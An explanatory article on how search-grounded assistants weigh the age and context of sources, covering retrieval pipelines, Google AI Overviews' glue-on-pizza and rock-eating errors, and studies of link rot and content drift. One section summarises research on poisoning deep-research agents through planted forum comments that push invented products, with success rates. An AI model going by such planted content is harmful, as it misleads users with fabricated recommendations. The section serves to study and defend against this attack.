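# How search-grounded assistants should weigh the age and original context of sources

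## How an assistant finds, reads and cites a web page

A search-grounded assistant is a chatbot or research agent that retrieves web pages and bases its answer on them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do this when search is on. The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software fetches documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. A model on its own has no information about events after its training data ends. With search, it can answer questions about last week and link to sources the user can check.

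People using an ordinary search engine choose among the pages themselves. They can see the date on a page, the look of the site and the replies under a post, and can often tell in seconds that a page is a joke or has not been updated since 2009. An assistant chooses pages for the user, mostly from short passages of plain text that lack many of these cues.

Suppose a user asks on 5 December 2026, "Who coaches this football club?" The club dismissed its coach, Ruiz, on 10 November after more than five years and appointed Berg two days later. Hundreds of web pages still list Ruiz as the coach, and a few dozen list Berg.

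### From the question to a list of pages

The model may not search at all. According to *Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. A request to draft a letter to a club's coach calls for a search less obviously than a question about who the coach is, and assistants handle such requests worse. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of direct and indirect requests about people who had recently died or left office. In one pair, the direct request was whether Anne Hidalgo, who left office in March 2026, was still mayor of Paris, and the indirect one was which leaders of major European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. For office-holders, accuracy was a median of 15 points lower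 on the indirect requests, even when the models used their own search tools and high reasoning effort. In further runs, where the researchers could follow every search, about half of the failures on office-holders occurred when the agent never searched specifically for whether the person still held the post.

If the model does search, it writes its own query. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual methods: rewording the question, breaking it into sub-questions, adding related terms, or drafting a hypothetical answer and looking for text that resembles it. The last method is weak here because a model that learned Ruiz's name in training will draft a sentence about Ruiz, and the search will favour pages that match it.

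Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded how ChatGPT handled 80 questions, twenty times each, between March and July 2026. In the two model settings covered in full, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, no recorded search query matched the user's wording. When the question was in Chinese, about two thirds of the runs searched only in English, so they might miss a local newspaper's report that a Chinese club had dismissed its coach. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, give a wrong date in the query as an example of a failure that occurs before retrieval. A model that assumes it is still 2025 and adds that year to the query will get last season's coach.

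The query then goes to an index, a stored catalogue of pages that crawler programs have visited and copied. The results reflect each page as it was when a crawler last visited. AWS's *Web Search*, which Amazon's cloud division offers to developers, currently takes both its search results and its page texts from a stored snapshot rather than the live web. OpenAI's tool has live access by default, but developers can restrict it to cached results. If a crawler last visited the club's site on 8 November, the stored copy lists Ruiz as coach, even if the site now lists someone else.

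Chance also affects which pages an assistant retrieves. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 pages per answer and cited six or seven, and that 44.5% of the addresses it retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the twenty runs. Two people who ask about the coach on the same afternoon may therefore get answers from different pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined 90 days of answers to commercial questions and found that ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved.

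### Passages, previews and reranking

Search systems for assistants often split each page into passages, typically a few hundred words long, then index and rank these passages and show them to the model instead of the whole page. A long article on a sports club might be split into passages on its founding, stadium and coach. The date and author's name are at the top of the article and a correction may be at the bottom, so the model can easily receive the passage on the coach without any of them. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) describes a test engine that addresses this by pairing every passage with information about the whole page.

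Forum threads are harder to interpret. When a fan posts "Great news, Ruiz has signed until 2060" under a report of Ruiz's dismissal, everybody in the thread knows it's a joke. Read without the thread, the post looks like a factual statement about a contract.

A model called a reranker then reorders the first batch of search results before the assistant reads anything. The one in *SAGEO Arena* scores each passage against the query separately. A reranker that works this way cannot detect that the Berg passage overrides the Ruiz passage. It also may not have the passages' dates. In *FRESCO*, a test of rerankers, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) supplied dates by appending a timestamp to the text of every passage.

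At this point the assistant may still have only a list of results. In the test behind *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), each search gave the agent five titles with 500-character previews. The agent could open any of the pages, but the software cut the text off at 6,000 characters, roughly a thousand words of English. In a long thread, the post that corrects the others may well come after that cutoff. OpenAI's reasoning models can also search for a word within an open page, which is quick but skips the surrounding text. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write code that filters the results before it reads them. A filter that keeps only sentences with the word "coach" would remove the line with the date.

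### Answering and citing

The page an assistant opens may not be the live version. In its *Web fetch tool* documentation, Anthropic warns that the tool Claude uses to open pages caches results and may not return the latest version. Classmethod (2026) gives an example in *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*. A writer at the company, which resells Claude, asked Claude about the limits of a new kind of table in Slack. Claude answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters and linked to the right page, but that page listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The writer thought an outdated cached copy was the most likely cause, and got the old figures again after switching models. This is one anecdote, but an awkward one, because the citation was correct except that the assistant had apparently read an earlier version of the page.

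The same documentation, which dates from the time of the Claude 4.6 models, describes two limits that matter for reading threads. The tool could not read pages that a browser assembles with JavaScript, and it could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Because of the second limit, an assistant that had only one post could not guess the address of the surrounding discussion and open it.

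The model then writes its answer from the retrieved texts. Some of these will be distractors, documents that support a wrong answer, such as an old profile of Ruiz. Hu and colleagues also describe distractors that are newer than the right page but about something else, such as last week's appointment of a coach for the club's women's team. Others are old claims that a site has republished under a new date.

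Finally, the system attaches citations. In Google's documentation for Gemini, each citation links a stretch of the answer to a web address and a page title. OpenAI and AWS use the same fields, and Anthropic adds up to 150 characters of the cited text. None of these citations has a date field. Anthropic's search results include `page_age`, which shows when the site was last updated, but the citation omits it. The model can still write "as of 8 November" in its sentence, but the citation format doesn't require it. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) also notes that a link can fail to support the sentence it is attached to.

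### The four dates of a page

A page's date of first publication is when it went online. Its date of last edit is when somebody last changed it, however slightly, and its date of last crawl is when a search engine or cache last copied it. A stated fact has a valid time, which is the period during which it is true. For "Ruiz is head coach", the valid time runs from July 2021 to 10 November 2026. After that day the claim is superseded, meaning that it was true when written but a newer fact has replaced it.

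An and colleagues use separate notation for the period when a fact is valid and the date of the passage that states it. They write a fact as (*s*, *r*, *o*, *t*ₛ, *t*ₑ), which stands for a subject, a relation, an object, and the start and end of the fact's validity. A passage has its own timestamp, τ_c, and a question has the time at which the user asks it, τ_q. The fact (this club, head coach, Ruiz, July 2021, 10 November 2026) answers the question "Who coaches this club?" only if *t*ₛ ≤ τ_q ≤ *t*ₑ. The passage's timestamp is not part of that condition and is at most a clue to whether *t*ₑ has passed. If the user asks who coached the club in 2023, a page that names Ruiz as coach gives the right answer, however old it is.

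Two invented pages show how much the dates can differ. The first is a league directory's entry on the club, in which an editor corrected the stadium's capacity yesterday but did not change the line about the coach. The second is a ten-year-old news report that a neighbouring club had appointed Okafor, who still has the job.

| | Directory entry, this club | News report, neighbouring club |
|---|---|---|
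| First published | 3 March 2015 | 9 August 2016 |
| Last edited | 4 December 2026 | never |
| Last crawled | 4 December 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Coach | Ruiz | Okafor |
| Valid time of the fact | July 2021 to 10 November 2026 | August 2016 to the present |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | superseded | true |

An edit date is evidence only about the lines the editor looked at. An assistant that trusted pages because they were recently edited would wrongly accept the directory entry and reject the news report.

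In a test by An and colleagues, a reranker has to find the one good passage among 51 for questions such as "Who is handling the head coaching duties for Tottenham Hotspur?" Some of the other 50 passages come from old versions of a Wikipedia article and contain outdated facts. Others come from the same up-to-date version as the good passage but do not contain the answer.

The "byline date" in Google's search results is Google's estimate of when a publisher put the page online or significantly updated it. Google bases the estimate on several factors because any one of them can be unreliable. It tells publishers not to enter the date of the events that the page describes, which is sensible for a byline but means that the byline date leaves out the valid time by design.

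### Dead, changed and orphaned pages

Link rot occurs when a web address stops working. For example, the club redesigns its site, and the announcement of Berg's appointment now returns an error. Content drift occurs when the address still works but the page has changed since somebody cited it. The club's coaching staff page had Ruiz at the top in October and has Berg there now, so a citation from October no longer supports its sentence. Test sets have this problem too. Of the faulty reference answers that Hu and colleagues found in existing test sets, 76% had gone out of date, and another 10% relied on pages that no longer supported them.

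A dead link in an assistant's answer may also point to a page that never existed. A dead URL is called stale if an archive shows that the page once existed, and hallucinated if there is no archived copy. The model probably invented a hallucinated URL, but archives have gaps, so this isn't certain.

An orphaned page is a page or copy that has lost its date, author, parent site or thread. If another website copies the fan's joke about Ruiz without the discussion around it, that copy is orphaned and may mislead readers even if it reproduces the post exactly.

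The joke has lost its context. The term for this, context collapse, comes from research on social media. For *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2011) talked to Twitter users about the audiences they imagined when they posted. In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, they wrote that Twitter "flattens multiple audiences into one". Their subject is the writer, who has to address friends, colleagues and strangers at once. Search-grounded assistants face the problem as readers, so here context collapse means the loss of audience, tone and surrounding replies when someone or something reads a post outside the place its author wrote it for.

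### Does age count in itself?

This leaves open whether age and lost context are themselves reasons for an assistant to give a source less weight, or only evidence of other reasons to do so.

If a source's age and missing context are only evidence of whether its claim is reliable, they stop mattering once the assistant has checked the claim some other way. A page about Ruiz may be out of date because clubs change coaches, and a post without its thread may have been a joke or been corrected an hour later. Once the neighbouring club confirms that Okafor is still there, the report on Okafor's appointment counts in full. Age also doesn't matter for facts that never change. The sample search in Anthropic's documentation is for the mathematician Claude Shannon's date of birth, and for that a page from 2006 is as good as one from this morning. If age counts in itself, the Okafor report and the 2006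 page both lose weight anyway.

Penalizing a page for its age alone looks hard to defend, except on practical grounds. An assistant has a preview, a few seconds and often no means of checking, so a blunt rule against old pages may do better than no rule. But such a rule creates recency bias, a preference for newer-looking material that goes beyond what the question calls for. It is also easy to exploit, since a site can put a new date on an old claim.

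Much therefore depends on which provenance signals an assistant has. A provenance signal is any machine-readable sign of when and where a text originated, who wrote it, or what happened to it later. A simple example is the `page_age` field, which would give 4 December 2026 for the directory entry without showing that the editor had changed only the stadium's capacity figure.

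## Incident reports of jokes and forum posts given as advice

In May 2024 Google rolled out AI Overviews, answers that a language model writes from search results and that appear above the ordinary links, to all users in the United States. Within two weeks somebody searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza" and shared a screenshot of the answer. The answer first suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, then adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue", according to Futurism's *In Deep Dish*.

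Internet users traced the answer to its apparent source, an eleven-year-old Reddit comment. A user named Fucksmith had posted it in a thread about how to keep cheese from sliding off a slice of pizza. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes more of the comment, in which Fucksmith promised that the glue would add "a little unique flavor" and expressed a preference for Elmer's, a brand of school glue. Google later confirmed only that the advice came from discussion forums. Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year for content at the time, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million*.

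### What would have prevented the glue answer

A rule that gave old pages less weight might have kept the comment out, but only by luck. The reasons cheese slides off pizza had not changed in the eleven years since the comment was posted, and the rule would have reduced the weight of every serious answer of that age by the same amount.

In June 2024, developer Colin McMillen noticed that AI Overviews was again recommending glue when people searched for how much to add to pizza, this time drawing on news articles about the original mistake, 9to5Google reported. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) identifies the cited page as a Business Insider article. The article was a few weeks old at most, so a preference for recent pages would have favoured it. It had described the glue advice as a blunder, but the answer repeated the advice without saying so.

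The rest of the thread would have given limited help in identifying the comment as a joke. The thread was about a real cooking problem, so its topic gave no hint of one. Foodie's *PSA — Please Don't Use Glue To Make Cheese Stick To Pizza* reports that several upvotes had put the comment at the top of the thread, but people upvote jokes because they are funny, and software can easily misread those votes as agreement. Replies help if somebody has written "don't do this", but people rarely explain a joke that everyone gets. The thread is more informative now, because users filled it in May 2024 with remarks about Google's mistake. They also filled it with other bad advice from AI Overviews, which is a new hazard for any system that reads one passage at a time.

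The best clue that the comment was a joke was its mention of the "unique flavor" of school glue. Hardly anyone who reads that will take the recipe seriously, but the answer left out that phrase while keeping the quantity and the word "non-toxic". Researchers have since run controlled experiments with sarcastic passages to test whether models detect such cues.

Fucksmith's posting history might have shown a habit of joking, but that is weaker evidence because many people joke in one thread and give sound advice in another. An assistant would also have to look up who wrote every comment it read.

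A plausibility check would have worked best. A model can judge whether people should eat glue without knowing the date, the thread or the author, and doing so would have caught the June error too. The check has to be about eating, because a model that merely looked for a second page about glue on pizza could have found one. According to Foodie, food photographers mix glue into mozzarella to make the cheese stretch for the camera.

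### Satire and an April Fools' story

Another answer from the same weeks shows that even a partial plausibility check may not be enough. Gruber (2024) recorded Google's reply to "how many rocks should i eat". According to the reply, geologists at UC Berkeley recommended eating at least one small rock a day for the minerals and vitamins, but some people advised against eating pebbles regularly because they can get stuck in the large intestine. The reply included the decisive objection but presented it as one side of a debate.

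The recommendation to eat at least one small rock per day was a joke from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* traces it to a 2021 headline. But AI Overviews cited a repost, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), on the site of ResFrac, a geological software company. ResFrac had reposted the text because the article's photograph showed one of its advisers. Readers of The Onion know that its articles are jokes, but on ResFrac's site the same text appeared under the name of a company with real expertise in rocks. A system that judged the page by its host would therefore have rated it as more reliable than the original. ResFrac did link to the full article, and an assistant that followed the link would have found the source.

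A plausibility check won't catch a believable joke. The BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* describes such a case from 2025. Ben Black, who runs a news site for the Welsh town of Cwmbran, wrote for April Fools' Day in 2020 that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked the story as a prank that afternoon. By the next day, a national news site had picked it up without his permission, and he never got that copy removed. Five years later, AI Overviews displayed text saying that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts, above a link to a website for learner drivers that made the same claim.

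Cwmbran is a planned town with many roundabouts, so the claim doesn't sound absurd. The original's date would have helped identify it as a joke, because it was published for 1 April. The article's age of five years is irrelevant. A copy published on another site a day later may lack even the 1 April date, and the copies never included Black's correction.

### Google's explanation and fixes

Google responded in the blog post *AI Overviews* while the screenshots were still circulating. It said the feature generally does not invent things, because it shows only information that top search results support. It attributed the errors to misreading queries or nuances of language, and to a shortage of good pages.

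Practically nobody had searched for the rocks query before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious page discussed the subject. Google calls this kind of shortage a "data void". It limits what discounting pages can do, because a discount changes the order of results and helps only if there is a better page to move up. If the only page on a subject is satire, it will rank first however heavily it is discounted. The assistant then has to answer from its own general knowledge or give no answer.

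Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews and described some of them. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should not produce an AI Overview, limited the use of satire and humour, and limited forum posts and other user-generated content that could mislead people seeking advice. It also restricted AI Overviews for kinds of queries where they had not proved helpful. None of the changes it described gives a page less weight for being old. The closest to an age rule was an existing policy of trying not to show AI Overviews for hard news, where freshness matters.

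Outside measurements suggest that Google also showed AI Overviews much less often. Roytburg cites the marketing firm BrightEdge, which found that the share of searches with an AI Overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures, saying BrightEdge had used an unrepresentative set of queries. Tom's Guide's *Google continues to backpedal away from AI Overviews*, also drawing on BrightEdge, reported that Reddit and Quora had almost disappeared as sources.

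The glue and rocks answers and their source pages show how a joke can get into an answer, but not how common the errors were. People shared these screenshots because they were funny, and correct answers would rarely have been shared. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake and that some users seemed to be typing nonsense to provoke mistakes. The company reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but that figure counts harmful or obscene answers and leaves out those that are merely wrong.

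Measuring an error rate requires a fixed set of questions and a count of both right and wrong answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the AI company Oumi did this for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found that AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved to a newer model. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, so the results are weak evidence of how often AI Overviews present jokes as cooking advice.

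### Labelled forum quotations since May 2026

Two years after the glue answer, Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that Google's AI answers would include previews of public discussions, social media posts and other first-hand sources. Links would show more context, such as the creator's name, handle or community name. In Google's example, someone who wants to photograph the northern lights sees quotations about exposure time from a photography forum, with a link to the full conversation.

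In March, Google removed a feature that gathered health advice from online discussions. eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) reports that the company said it was simplifying the results page and denied that safety was the reason.

The new label restores some of the context missing from the glue answer. In 2024, the comment appeared as just another tip in Google's own list. A quotation with a name attached shows that one person wrote it and where, and in this case the username alone would have made most readers wary. But the presentation can undo some of that benefit. Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* points out that Google's sample screenshot placed quotations from Reddit, other forums and blogs under the heading "Expert Advice". Google told Engadget that the heading varies.

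The announcement does not mention dates, votes or replies, so a reader would not learn from the label that a tip was eleven years old or that the next person in the thread had called it dangerous. Readers could judge the tone only from the quoted sentence, and they would miss the glue joke if that sentence were the one about quantity rather than the one about flavour. Adding votes could make the problem worse, because the glue comment scored well. Markup for forum threads could supply the dates and replies in machine-readable form.

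Readers can find all of the missing context by clicking through to the source, but those who don't click will miss it. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) reports that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, argued in July that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit". He has an obvious interest in those clicks. The label also helps only human readers. Google's announcement does not suggest that the model writing the answer gets any better at distinguishing jokes from advice.

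### Comments planted on purpose

Fucksmith can't have been trying to fool an AI search engine that didn't exist until eleven years later, but other people now have a reason to try. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested whether a short comment planted in a forum thread could change the recommendations of research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations.

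The three researchers, from Cornell Tech, tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions on subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and dating apps. Their software changed the search results before they reached the agent, so that a page appeared to recommend something that does not exist. They posted nothing on the real web. With one altered page per topic, the invented name appeared in 37% of STORM's reports, 31% of Co-STORM's and 22% of OmniThink's. In the runs where the search returned the altered page, the rates ranged from 38% to 51%.

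In those runs the agents saw only short previews. When the researchers gave them whole Reddit threads, this time with three altered pages per topic, the invented name still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which the search had returned an altered page. The surrounding discussion was therefore not enough to protect the agents. However, the simulation was hard on them in one respect, because no real user had a chance to contradict the planted comment or vote it down, and no moderator could delete it.

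Discounting older sources would not help here and could backfire, since a planted comment is likely to be among the newest in its thread. Judging plausibility seems to have helped somewhat. When the invented product was a cryptocurrency, STORM never recommended it, and the other two systems did so in at most 30% of the runs that returned the altered page. The researchers suspect that language models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

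Zhang and colleagues attacked three systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Current models may be harder to fool. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presented the finding as one about the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but the study did not attack either. For OpenAI's and Google's research agents, the researchers only counted citations, and found that user-generated pages made up 0.4% of OpenAI's and 12.1% of Gemini's.

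After an early draft of the study appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported that such attempts were already under way. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, which recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that the FBI has since accused an Oregon man of using manipulated AI Overviews to pose as an NFL player.

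Zhang and colleagues also tried the bluntest defence, blocking eight large user-generated sites. The average quality score of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the score is not very sensitive to the loss of first-hand experience, which is the main reason to read a forum.

Without a block, the agents depend on other people to clean up the pages. Triedman told 404 Media that the agents increasingly rely on the judgement of subreddit moderators and Wikipedia editors. But a moderator who deletes a planted comment cannot remove it from the cached copies that some assistants read.

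## Measurements of dead links and changed pages

Many web pages disappear while other pages still link to them. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2024) measured how often this happens. For each year from 2013 to 2023, they randomly sampled about 91,000 pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected copies of web pages every month since 2008. In October and early November 2023, they requested all of these pages again, about a million in total.

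A quarter of the sampled pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023, which Common Crawl had copied only about half a year earlier. For 16% of the sample, the page was missing but its site still worked, and for the other 9% the entire site was gone.

The year in these figures is when Common Crawl copied the page, so the 2013 sample includes pages that were already old. Losses did not rise steadily with age. By late 2023, 26% of the pages copied in 2017 were gone, compared with 32% of those copied in 2019.

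The researchers counted a page as dead only if its domain was missing from the internet's directory of names or its server returned one of nine error codes, such as 404 ("Not Found"). They counted "soft 404s", error pages sent with the code for success, as alive. The true loss is therefore probably somewhat larger, although a few of the nine codes can indicate a temporary fault.

Chapekis and colleagues also followed links from pages that were online in 2023. On Wikipedia, 54% of pages had at least one dead link among their references, though only 11% of all references were dead. On news sites, 23% of pages had a broken link and 5% of links were broken. The figures for government sites were 21% and 6%, with city governments doing worst. The most visited fifth of news sites did no better than the least visited fifth.

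Social media posts disappear faster. Of nearly 5 million tweets from spring 2023, 18% were no longer public by mid-June. The figure for replies was only 12%, so a reply can outlast the post it answers, and an assistant may find the reply without the original post.

The share of dead links rose more steeply with age in a single newspaper. John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard examined links in New York Times articles from 1996 to mid-2019 for the Columbia Journalism Review. According to the excerpt in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2021), 6% of the links to specific pages were dead in articles from 2018, 43% in articles from 2008 and 72% in articles from 1998.

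### How many dead pages an archive holds

David Rosenthal, a digital preservation specialist, criticised Pew on DSHR's Blog for ignoring decades of work on archiving the web. A page that is dead at its original address may still be readable elsewhere. Pew later shared its list of addresses with the Internet Archive, the nonprofit that runs the Wayback Machine, a public collection of saved web pages. In April 2026, the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reported how many of the dead pages the Wayback Machine held.

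The Internet Archive had copies of about 38% of the dead pages in the post's sample from 2013. The post's summary mistakenly says roughly 15%, which is the share of all the sampled pages from that year that were both dead and archived. The calculation multiplies the 38% of pages that were dead by the 38% of those that had copies (0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 0.14, which the post gives as about 15%). The Internet Archive repeats the mistaken wording on a help page.

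| Share of all sampled pages | Dead | Dead, with an archived copy | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages from 2013 | 38% | about 15% | about 23% |
| General web pages, 2013 to 2023 | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| All of Pew's pages and links, including news, government and Wikipedia | 26% | 16% | 10% |

The second row suggests that the Archive holds about half of the dead pages, but this figure is too high to apply to dead pages in general. The sample came from Common Crawl, and the Wayback Machine has taken in Common Crawl's own data from recent years, so it has almost every page from the sample's last three years. The row for 2013 is a better guide to how likely a dead page is to have an archived copy. However, the analysis left out smaller archives, which would add some copies.

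The Internet Archive counted a page as rescued if it had any copy of it. It did not check what the copy showed or whether it dated from when the page was cited.

### Pages that changed at the same address

A check of error codes can't detect content drift, because the address still works. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) measured this drift in web pages cited by scientific articles. In their examples, the home page of a neutrino observatory changed completely in about three months, while a page at the University of Hawaii's Institute for Astronomy stayed the same for 19 years.

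Measuring drift requires knowing what a page showed when the author cited it. For each of just over a million web references in articles from 1997 to 2012, the researchers searched 19 web archives for the last copy made before the article came out and the first copy made after it. If the two copies scored as identical on four measures of textual similarity, they accepted them as a record of what the author had cited. Only about 30% of the references passed this test. For 14% the archives had no copy, and many of the rest had copies that differed from each other or were all made before publication or all after it. An archived copy therefore often shows a different version of the page from the one the author cited.

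In August 2015 the researchers compared the accepted copies with the live web. About a fifth of the addresses returned nothing. Of the 241,091 pages they could compare, 76% had changed.

That figure includes trivial edits, because any difference in the text counted. With a more lenient cutoff of 80 points out of 100 for similarity, about 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 still passed three years later. But a lenient cutoff can miss important changes in meaning. *Scholarly Context Adrift* gives the example of "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds", which get an average similarity of 91.8 although they state opposite things. Similarly, if a football club replaces Ruiz with Berg on a long staff page, the score will hardly move, even if that is the fact the user asked about.

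The sample also excluded pages that changed between the two archived copies. These were the most changeable pages, so the true rate of drift may be higher. Many of the references, however, were to the home pages of projects and software, where a change does little harm. The most cited address was the home page of the programming language R, and an author who cites it usually means the language rather than the wording of the page on a given day.

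Jones and colleagues describe a study of the UK Web Archive in which about 60% of addresses had died or changed beyond recognition after two years. In three Harvard law journals, between 27% and 34% of web references still led to the material the author had cited. By 2014, nearly half of the links in US Supreme Court opinions led to changed or missing content, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article.

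For readers who check citations, a changed page is a worse problem than a dead link. A dead link produces an error message, so readers know something is missing, but a changed page looks like any other, and they may conclude that the citing author or assistant misread it.

### Addresses with new owners

Sometimes a whole domain changes hands because its owner stops paying for it, the registration lapses, and someone else buys it. *Is This a Good Title?* (2010) gives the example of Hypertext 2006, an academic conference whose pages moved to a new address while the old one came to show unrelated content.

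*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), a study from Old Dominion University and the Internet Archive, looked up 7 million domains and found that 30% no longer had a working entry in the Domain Name System (DNS). Most of these domains may never find a new buyer. Neither this study nor Pew's shows how many do, because neither examined the contents of pages that still loaded. Both would count a conference site that has become a casino advertisement as live.

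After a domain is sold, links from universities and newspapers to the old site still point to the address, and a search engine that treats such links as a sign of quality may rank the new site higher than it deserves. An assistant that trusted long-established domains would make the same mistake. It should treat the site as a new source from the day the domain changed hands, and judge an archived copy from before that day by its original owner.

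### Whether a dead link is evidence against a claim

Pages go offline when a publisher redesigns its site, goes bankrupt or forgets to renew a domain. Publishers also delete pages to save money, to avoid a lawsuit or because the pages were wrong. Of these reasons, only errors and sometimes the threat of a lawsuit bear on whether a page was reliable.

Some old evidence suggests that most dead links point to pages that have moved. *Is This a Good Title?* describes a study from 2000, which found that between 23% and 53% of the web addresses in computer science papers from 1994 to 1999 no longer worked, depending on the year. After a thorough search, partly by hand, the researchers found all but 3%. The web was much smaller then, and these were academic pages, so the result may not hold for a blog or a local newspaper today.

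How much a dead link should count depends on how much likelier false pages are to die than true ones:

odds that the claim is false, given a dead link = earlier odds × P(dead | false) / P(dead | true)

Suppose that 10% of a group of pages from 2013 are wrong. Suppose also that 38% of the pages, right or wrong, have disappeared for ordinary reasons, which is the rate Pew found, and that publishers have taken down 5% of the wrong pages that would otherwise have survived. Then 41% of the wrong pages are gone, compared with 38% of the right ones. A dead link therefore raises the chance that the page was wrong from 10% to about 11%, which is hardly worth acting on.

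The same calculation for pages from 2023, only 8% of which were dead, gives about 15%. If publishers took down half of their wrong pages instead of 5%, the results would be 17% for 2013 and 43% for 2023. The 10%, 5% and 50% are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Few recent pages disappear for ordinary reasons, so a missing recent page is more suspicious than a missing old one. A rule that penalised older dead sources more heavily would therefore be backwards.

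How a link failed also matters. When an entire domain disappears, all its pages go with it, accurate or not, so the loss is almost no evidence of whether any particular page was accurate. If only one page is missing from a working site, the publisher may have removed it on purpose or may just have reorganised the site.

The data on tweets come closest to showing why content disappears. Chapekis and colleagues found that in about 60% of the cases where a tweet disappeared, the whole account had gone private or been suspended or deleted. In the other 40%, the user had deleted the single tweet, for reasons the study could not establish. About 6% of all the tweets disappeared and later came back, so a missing tweet has not always been withdrawn.

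### Which pages survive

Search engines mostly index pages that are still online, so an assistant sees the surviving pages, which differ from those that have died. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) estimated how long addresses last, using 27.3 million that the Internet Archive had saved between 1996 and 2021. It used Kaplan-Meier analysis, which can estimate lifetimes even when some of the addresses still work. Half of all addresses were dead within two years. The half-life was nine years for the home pages of sites and one year for pages deeper in a site.

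Only 35% of these addresses still worked in 2023, a much lower share than Pew found. The sample goes back further than Pew's and comes from a different collection, so the two figures do not contradict each other. The team called its results preliminary.

The difference between home pages and deep pages is bad for assistants, because the answer to a specific question is usually on a deep page. Suppose a local newspaper reported in 2021 why the club had hired Ruiz, and the newspaper then closed. The league directory, which has one line about the coach, is still online. A user who asks about the appointment will get an answer from the directory, or from a fan site that somebody kept paying to host.

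A site that stays online has an owner with the money or patience to keep it running. That owner may also care about accuracy, as the owner of a good reference work does, but advertising can fund a site full of junk too. The comment about glue on pizza was still online after eleven years because Reddit was still running. Counting how many pages agree is also unreliable, because dead pages drop out of the count and a claim can look unanimous when the sites that disputed it have closed.

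### Publishers that block the Internet Archive

Archived copies are the obvious remedy for dead and changed pages, but news publishers have been making them harder to get since late 2025. That is when The New York Times began what the Wayback Machine's director called a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. It also reports that 241 news sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of the Archive's four crawlers. By May 2026 the number was 382, including more than 340 local news sites, according to a Nieman Lab analysis cited in heise online's *Fighting AI training*. El País and Le Monde were also on the list. Reddit blocks the Archive's main crawler too, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026).

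The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive without paying. A spokesman for the Times told reporters that this was already happening. The fear has some basis, since a 2023 Washington Post analysis found data from the Archive in major training datasets. But a Nieman Lab journalist, quoted by the Archive, said that none of the publishers interviewed could point to direct evidence that an AI company had scraped their articles through the Wayback Machine.

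The counts come from robots.txt, a file in which a site lists what crawlers may copy. They measure how many sites object, not how many articles the Archive has missed. The Archive said in 2017 that it would no longer always follow these files, though heise online reports that it seems to be following them here.

Blocks also differ in whether they affect new copies or existing ones. A block on the crawler stops new copies, so an article not already saved will have no archived copy if it goes offline next year. Readers can lose access to older copies as well, because the Archive has long been willing to remove content when publishers ask, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. WIRED reported that the Guardian lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Archive's public interface and API, so an assistant could not use those copies even though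 they exist.

Without a public archived copy, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a newspaper has changed an article after publication. The Next Web notes that journalists have relied on the Wayback Machine to check for such changes, and that Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles archived there.

The blocks will also make it harder to tell stale URLs from hallucinated ones. As more newspapers block the Archive, more real articles will disappear from the web without an archived copy, and an assistant that cited one of them correctly will appear to have made up the URL.

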